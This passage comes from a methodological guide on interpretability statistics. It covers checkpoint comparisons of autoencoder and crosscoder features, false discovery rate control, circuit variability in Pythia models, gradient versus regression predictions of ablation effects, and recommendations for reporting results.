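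A feature may change long before the first checkpoint at which it is significant, because the test will miss a 20% change at most checkpoints. To claim that a feature changed between the eleventh and twelfth checkpoints, the researcher has to test the difference between those two checkpoints directly.

A change in a feature also does not establish a change in what the model computes. Makou and colleagues extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models for a copying task, using common words in some prompts and rare words in others. The circuits differed between word frequencies, but they also differed between repeated extractions at the same frequency. Connections found only with rare words also helped with common ones, and vice versa. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared by most of the circuits recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The researchers found no reliable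 evidence that the models processed rare and common words differently.

Guo and colleagues tested how well a statistical association predicts the effect of switching off a feature. They studied four pairs of a model and an autoencoder on up to eleven tasks, such as naming a country's capital, and selected features by running BH at q = 0.05 within each task. They then switched off the selected features one at a time on held-out prompts and measured the change in the log-probability of the correct answer. They predicted this change in two ways, from a regression of the log-probability on the strength of the feature's direction at the final token and from the gradient, which measures how sensitive the output is to a small change in the activations. Among cases with a nonzero effect, the regression prediction had the right sign in 17 to 35%, depending on the model, and the gradient prediction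 in 91 to 97%.

Random guesses about the sign would be right half the time. The regression's score was lowered because it used only the final token and predicted no change when the feature was inactive there, which Guo and colleagues counted as wrong. Regressions on averages over the whole prompt mostly avoided this problem, but still disagreed in sign with the gradient-based estimate in 16 to 54% of cases. The gradient-based estimate itself became inaccurate for most features when the researchers steered with five times each feature's maximum activation. Guo and colleagues conclude that association scores are useful for finding candidates, but that a claim about an intervention needs evidence about that intervention.

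For the 197 features that passed the second test, the researcher could compute gradients at both checkpoints to choose which ones to switch off, then measure the effects on separate prompts. These measurements create another family of tests. Enkhbayar notes that interventions provide evidence that a feature matters but do not solve the multiple testing problem when a researcher tries thousands of features. Applying BH to the p-values from the interventions would limit the share of claims about behaviour that are false.

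### What to publish with the list

The report should describe exactly what the researcher tested. In the example, this includes the checkpoints, the source of the documents, the crosscoder and its seed, the 10% minimum, the rule that removed 8,768 features, and the choice of one combined p-value per feature. The report should also give q, state the dependence assumption behind the FDR guarantee, mark the features that BY would also select, and disclose any other thresholds, checkpoints or measurements that the researcher tried.

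The size of each change should be estimated from the new documents. In the original documents, a feature like the one in the example needs an estimated change of about 22% to get onto the list, so if its true change were 20%, it would be listed only when chance exaggerated the change. Ordinary 95% confidence intervals from the new documents avoid this bias. Near-duplicate features should be listed as a group, so that readers don't mistake 40 copies of one change for 40 separate findings.

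The results of the checks belong next to the list, including how often the sign flips produced a long list and how widely the false discovery proportion varied with planted changes. The smallest change the analysis could reliably detect is just as important, because without it readers may assume that unflagged features stayed the same. Makou and colleagues, for example, report that the test behind their negative result had an 80% chance of detecting an accuracy advantage of 0.013 to 0.026, depending on the model.

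Finally, the researcher should release all 480,000 p-values with their estimates and standard errors, including those for unflagged features. Other researchers can then apply a different level, family or correction. To repeat the sign flips or estimate the correlations between features, they will also need the measurements for each document.
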